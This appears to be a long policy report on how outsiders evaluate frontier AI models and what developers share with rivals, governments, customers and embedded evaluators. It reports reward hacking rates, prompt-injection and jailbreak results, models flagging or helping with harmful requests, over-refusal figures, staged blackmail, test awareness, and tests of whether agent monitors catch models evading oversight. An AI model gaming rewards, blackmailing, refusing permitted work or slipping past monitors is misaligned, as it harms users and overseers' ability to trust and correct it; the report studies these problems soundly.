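Anyone who can use a released model can test it without waiting for its developer to publish test results. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026).

One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times. A reader would need the number of runs to judge whether Astra is really better than the Anthropic models, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too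 large to raise the same doubt.

In another test, of prompt injection, Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, the best result of any model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google makes both the model that best resisted prompt injection and one of the worst for reward hacking. A customer who picked a supplier by its reputation for safety, without checking how the particular model did on the particular risk, could choose badly.

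Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but there are others. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 tests. Its model came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership did not get it a good result, though a partner could still influence which risks are tested. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first for reward hacking. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but the best protection would be for someone else to repeat the tests.

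*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a similar comparison of safeguards, in which FAR.AI tried the same range of attacks on four leading models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in an area such as biology. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of finding one differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so a more inventive attacker might still find universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

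This kind of result can change how a reader understands the developer's documents. Google had judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach its capability threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If an attacker can get past the safeguards cheaply, Google's case for releasing the model depends almost entirely on that judgement being right.

Open models are the easiest for outsiders to examine, because a tester can run a copy privately and try to remove the safeguards. CAISI, the American government's test institute, has assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using its own tests alongside the results Z.ai had reported. Outsiders can therefore supply some of the information that companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek do not publish, but somebody has to pay for the work, and the results arrive after people have downloaded the model.

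Outsiders usually see only the version of a closed model with safeguards, so FAR.AI had to use mild chemistry questions as a substitute in 2025. Outsiders, like developers, also have to deal with models that recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for test awareness.

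Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. The Future of Life Institute limited its survey of dangerous-capability tests to publicly released models because companies disclose too little about their internal ones. These internal models may be the most capable, and staff may use them for months before the public hears of them. Bowen and colleagues want government test institutes to have access to models without their safeguards, under strict security, so that someone outside the company can check its claims.

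## Sharing results with rival developers, government test institutes and customers

Developers sometimes give competitors, government testers or customers test results that they would not publish, or enough access to run their own tests. How much of this becomes public depends on what the two sides agreed.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models through an API, the connection that outside software developers use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters would not block the tests. To avoid serious misunderstandings, the companies showed each other their findings before publishing them on 27 August.

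OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

| Tester | What the test measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
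| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without searching the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more things up |
| OpenAI | Deceptive behaviour in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Helping with clearly harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; Opus 4 resisted more; o3 and Sonnet 4 rarely helped |
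| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |

The most serious finding was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, and in most cases a simple, direct request was enough. However, Anthropic had given the models background instructions that encouraged cooperation, and it did not test the extra safeguards in ChatGPT. An ordinary ChatGPT user might therefore not have got the same help.

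Neither company presented its scores as a ranking, and the test designs could have made one misleading. Anthropic used a format for software tools that it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of conversations, which could make them look less capable than they are. OpenAI had developed almost all its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, which could make a rival's model look better than it is.

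OpenAI also found a fault in its own scoring. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from an automated grader that often marked tactful refusals as failures. OpenAI reported this finding even though it favoured a competitor.

Both companies said they had learned from the exercise. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed weaknesses it was already working on, and that some covered unfamiliar situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by the organisation using it. Bowman and colleagues said that they had learned about Claude's limitations from OpenAI's results, and had improved their own tests by testing OpenAI's models. But neither company named a fix it had made because of the other's findings. OpenAI said GPT-5 was better on misuse and flattery, and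 Anthropic said much the same about Opus 4.1, but both might have made these improvements anyway. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can test each other fairly, but weaker evidence that this makes models safer.

The exercise does not seem to have been repeated in that form. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising, and thought that publishing the tests themselves would reach more people. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. They had not concluded it, and the reported terms did not include a promise to publish the results. A binding agreement might stop a company from withdrawing after a bad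 result, but outsiders would learn about that result only if the companies also agreed to release it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Companies can exchange results continuously, and in confidence, through the Frontier Model Forum. This is an industry-funded nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. It covers three kinds of information:

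- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human supervision.

A member may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. This should prevent a company from using a rival's bad result in its advertising or in building a more powerful model.

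The agreement doesn't cover more ordinary problems with AI, or developers that aren't members. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which publish almost no results on dangerous capabilities, are not members and so have no right to the members' warnings. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May.

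According to the Forum, its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety procedures and details of security flaws. They also seem to have shared information that protects their businesses. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy it. The Forum's director argues in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that this is a safety problem too, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. He may be right, but companies would want to stop people copying their products anyway, so their cooperation on this is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing test result.

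The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but has not said what those improvements are. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone would enforce it. Since sharing is voluntary, a member that discovers a serious flaw can presumably keep it to itself.

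Confidentiality probably makes members more open. The same commenter expects a company's lawyers and press officers to approve sharing sensitive research with other developers more readily than publishing it. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part creates a duty to report to a regulator. That is plausible, though companies have an interest in keeping their discussions away from officials who could penalise them.

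### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rival developers can share, because companies that know each other's plans can more easily agree to compete less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, could apply to an agreement between AI companies to slow development, since a court might treat this as restricting output.

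Sharing a jailbreak with a rival is much safer legally than sharing commercial information. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies had in mind technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans.

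A dangerous-capability result for an unreleased model is harder to classify. A competitor could learn from it about a risk that its own next model will share, but the result also reveals how advanced the developer's work is and perhaps when the developer will have a product to sell. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about capabilities or release dates. "Capabilities of concern" is therefore probably the most delicate part of the Forum agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoided the problem in 2025 by testing only released models.

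Broader guidance is currently missing. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The Bloomberg report from April 2026 found that companies using the Forum were unsure what they could lawfully share.

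Companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption.

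For test results, Lehane and Kanter have the better argument. Amodei wanted companies to be able to coordinate a slower pace of development, which is much closer to what the Sherman Act prohibits than telling a rival about a flaw is. Still, a cautious lawyer might block a useful warning because the rules are unclear. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December.

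Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. By analogy, AI companies could probably compare test results, but they would take a serious risk if they agreed that none of them would offer stronger safeguards than the others.

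### Agreements with government test institutes

Unlike a rival, a government test institute can often examine a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI, the American institute, since 2024. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The companies voluntarily give CAISI access to unreleased models, which it tests for capabilities and national security risks. CAISI can therefore produce its own results instead of relying on a developer's summary. AISI, the British institute, also has agreements to work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

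Reporting a security flaw privately to the developer before making it public can protect customers. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. They could have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI, which said it fixed them within one business day. If CAISI had published the flaws first, attackers could have used them against customers before the repair. OpenAI described the case publicly that September.

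It is less clear who has the final say over publication when a problem can't be fixed quickly. AISI can evidently publish some unwelcome results, since it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks less than four weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. But readers cannot tell what else AISI found and kept private.

CAISI did not need an agreement to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because anyone can download the model. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it can probably criticise a foreign model more easily than an American company whose cooperation it needs.

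The American government may keep more of the results secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also directs security agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Officials could then use test methods that would be dangerous to publish, but the public might not even learn the conclusions.

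Developers may also hold back from showing CAISI more than they have agreed to because of what the rest of the government could do. CAISI cannot order a company to withdraw a model, but other parts of the government evidently can. The same month, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

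Companies also worry that information they voluntarily give officials could later become public. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on when this might happen. Strong confidentiality would probably encourage companies to share more, but it would also make it easier for an agency to withhold a result that people ought to know about.

### What customers can obtain

There is little public evidence that developers give customers safety results beyond those they publish, though large buyers may receive some under confidential contracts. Ordinary businesses seem to rely mainly on system cards, public comparisons and their own tests. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 findings, VentureBeat suggested that businesses could use them in their own evaluations of GPT-5. Because the findings were public, companies that were not customers could use them too.

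Government departments have far more bargaining power. Four frontier AI developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. A buyer of that size could insist on seeing test results. Recent American proposals have concentrated on other things. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, covers data ownership, licensing and the use of "American AI systems", according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

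S. 5601, a bill that Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026, comes closer. According to The Vanguard USA, it would apply to companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of models, and confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute risk to national security.

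The bill is a proposal, and most of it concerns the developer's security. A supplier could describe its defences against theft in detail without revealing how often its model disobeys instructions. The 72-hour rule might cover an alarming test result, but only if the supplier considered the risk acute. Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs", which suggests even one of the largest customers does not routinely get this information now.

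Customers could ask for more information without waiting for a law. A contract could require the developer to provide test results for the exact version it supplies, including results from tests run with safeguards off, and to report any serious flaw it discovers later. If the developer refused, the buyer would at least know what was missing. Small businesses have less leverage because losing one as a customer matters less to the developer.

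### Speed, candour and public benefit

The test institutes have the best documented record on speed because OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, though the flaws were ordinary enough to fix quickly. The Forum could be just as fast, but it has not published how long its warnings take to reach members or how quickly they act on them. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI was slow by comparison. They published nearly two months after testing ended, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by then. Customers may have to wait for a document or run their own tests, and by then they may have signed a contract.

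Companies are probably most candid about unreleased models with a test institute, because they have agreed to let the institute test those models. They may be franker with rivals about attacks, since rivals face the same attackers and can offer something in return, but they are unlikely to tell rivals about a capability that gives them a commercial lead. Salespeople have the least reason to share bad news with a customer, unless the customer asks a precise question and won't buy without an answer.

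The public learned most from the Anthropic–OpenAI exercise, since both companies published bad results about named models. People can also benefit from a confidential exchange if it leads to a repair, as the users of ChatGPT Agent did. The Forum may have produced many such repairs, but nobody outside it can check, and people who use a model from a non-member company may get no protection. When several companies' models share a flaw, the most useful course would be to warn all the affected developers privately, including those outside the Forum, and publish a description once they have had time to fix it. None of the agreements described here clearly requires this.

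## What outside evaluators may see and what they may publish

In summer 2026 METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to test how well the company monitors its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and, as agreed, published only a broad summary. An evaluator's contract largely determines how much the public learns from its work. It covers what the evaluator can see, whether the company must approve a report, what the company can remove, and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing.

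### Testing from outside and from inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, usually shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things.

Evaluators often have very little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

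An evaluator testing through an API can show that a model sometimes tries to avoid supervision. But even with more time, the evaluator could not tell whether the company's monitors would catch the attempt or whether anyone reads the alerts. The evaluator would have to examine the company's own systems to find that out.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluating developers from the inside. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. This lets them check each kind of evidence against the others. For example, if the company says in a policy that it monitors every agent, evaluators can test whether it does and ask engineers, who may know of undocumented exceptions.

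METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. According to METR, some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. They also want evaluators to be present continuously, because a finding can go out of date when the company changes its monitoring. A company that decides each time whether to invite evaluators may be more willing to invite them when it expects good results.

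### How a finding reaches the public

Suppose that evaluators inside a company find that its monitors missed a fifth of their test attacks. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure:

- No information. Outsiders do not know that anyone carried out a review.
- A statement that the review occurred. Outsiders learn the name of the company, the purpose and the dates. Some may wrongly assume that the company did well.
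- A summary report. Readers learn that the monitors missed many attacks, what access the evaluators had and what they recommend, but they see little of the evidence.
- A detailed report. Readers can also examine the methods, the evidence and the reasoning, and judge for themselves whether the conclusion is sound.

The evaluators would tell the company everything in all four cases, so it could repair the monitors even if the public never heard about them.

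If the company has to approve publication, it can block even the most important finding by refusing, or delay it by taking a long time to answer. A right to redact is more limited, at least in principle. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that a company could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

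It is hard to separate results that are security-sensitive from results that are only embarrassing. For example, the share of attacks that a monitor misses is embarrassing to the company, but publishing it might also encourage an attacker. A company could call that figure security-sensitive because it believes so or because it wants to hide it.

It therefore helps if evaluators can tell readers about a redaction. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had removed from the published version: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR on that, but they knew what kind of information was missing.

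An evaluator may also have the right to dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material. This gives the company a reason not to interpret the permitted categories too broadly, since an unjustified redaction could attract press coverage.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause that would let the company block publication of the findings but not disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. They think it could persuade hesitant companies to take part, though the public would not see the adverse findings. A suspicious reader could draw conclusions from a review with no published results, as Grossman's buyer does from a seller's silence, but only if the reader knew the evaluators had wanted to publish.

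Redaction terms matter less when the company writes the report itself, because it can leave evidence out instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a part of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

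### The agreements made in 2026

| Agreement | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI | A report that the companies could not veto, with only the non-public information they had approved; METR flagged a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant |
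| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI's agents, with six days on site; they could not query the model | A detailed report; OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
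| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | A report without approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR only | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar rights to the second tier |
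| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | Samples of saved model versions, test runs and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's own alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
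| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside the four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the operation very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. However, they did approve which non-public facts METR could include, so they controlled much of the evidence that readers could see.

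Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private report. This is the situation in Dye's model, where a firm with a bad result can hide among untested firms.

METR was unusually frank about the pressure it felt. It said it depends on good relations with the companies and had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out such claims seems reasonable to me, but the lack of comparisons is a loss, because a company that compares badly with its rivals has more reason to improve.

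OpenAI had broader redaction rights over the report on the Hugging Face attack. It originally offered the evaluators two days on site, and later agreed to two more visits so they could clear up questions and fix limitations in their drafts. The evaluators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

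Even so, the report was detailed and did not help OpenAI's reputation. METR and Redwood described the limits on their access and how significant the redactions were. A company with broad contractual power may decide not to use all of it. In this case, the reason may have been that the attack was already public and a heavily redacted report would have looked worse.

The test of OpenAI's monitoring overlapped with that investigation, but nobody outside was waiting for the results, and the public got much less. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August, and METR and Redwood published their summary ten weeks later, on 22 October. They had found several new weaknesses. Reuters reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

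UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about OpenAI's monitoring, and that they expected to be able to disclose more in future. A short return visit to test the repairs would have helped outsiders more than a longer summary.

Anthropic announced its three tiers on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

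Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to placing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. That comparison is too generous, because Anthropic chose METR, while bank inspectors work for a regulator that the bank cannot replace.

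SecureBio's position is much weaker. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. An evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to be agreeable, though I don't know of any evidence that this has influenced SecureBio.

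### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into how they handled sensitive information. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the firings.

Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and he says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. He says that OpenAI authorised him to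 speak with Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, and that he then shared a proposal on this with Greenblatt without including company secrets.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, a messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source.

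OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust but did not say publicly what information they had mishandled. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings.

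The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that using disappearing messages is a basic security practice. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

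Wang says OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information OpenAI meant, and the company may have a legitimate reason not to repeat it. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a communication rule while doing assigned work.

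The dismissals could make evaluation harder whichever account is correct. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed will probably say very little, so evaluators may never learn what to ask about. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a partial example because it encourages staff to share information and names the categories they must withhold. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from retaliation.

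Anthropic's excluded categories include model architecture, the internal design at the centre of the dispute at OpenAI. If Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder to follow, METR could probably notice the effect but might not be able to examine the cause.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

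Apollo got the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property.

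An unusual rule in Apollo's disclosure terms, which Zvi quotes, lets Apollo publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If Apollo found no record of this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over information that only employees can supply.

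METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this plan was "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the test's scope. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a second assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access.

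OpenAI will give assessors a good deal of access. They will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

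Zvi thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord but do not satisfy Altman's promise. The assessments are short, and the evaluators cannot access Slack, where employees discuss their work, and face limits on which staff they can speak to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluation team. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from the promise. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already said.

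The critics are right about access to people. An employee can usually message a colleague with a question, while OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to. The short duration of the access is weaker evidence of a broken promise. Charnock and colleagues say that Amodei committed to ongoing access, but they say only that Altman promised employee-like access. Balesni, however, remembers Altman promising continued access too.

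OpenAI could still meet the promise in a later phase. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi cites, considers the agreements a reasonable first step towards better-scoped evaluations with more access. But Anthropic had already given METR broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that employee-like access is impractical.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will choose someone else next time, even if the contract gives the evaluator complete control over the text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

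METR is less financially dependent on AI companies than most outside evaluators. It says it takes no payment from these companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It can therefore operate without AI companies' money, but it still needs their permission to assess unreleased models. METR has acknowledged that its need for access and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

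Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. Accenture could lose business if its evaluators found that those tools were unsafe. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

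Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models during training, which Zvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. This may well make the models safer, but it is a poor substitute for a review written for the public.

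Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

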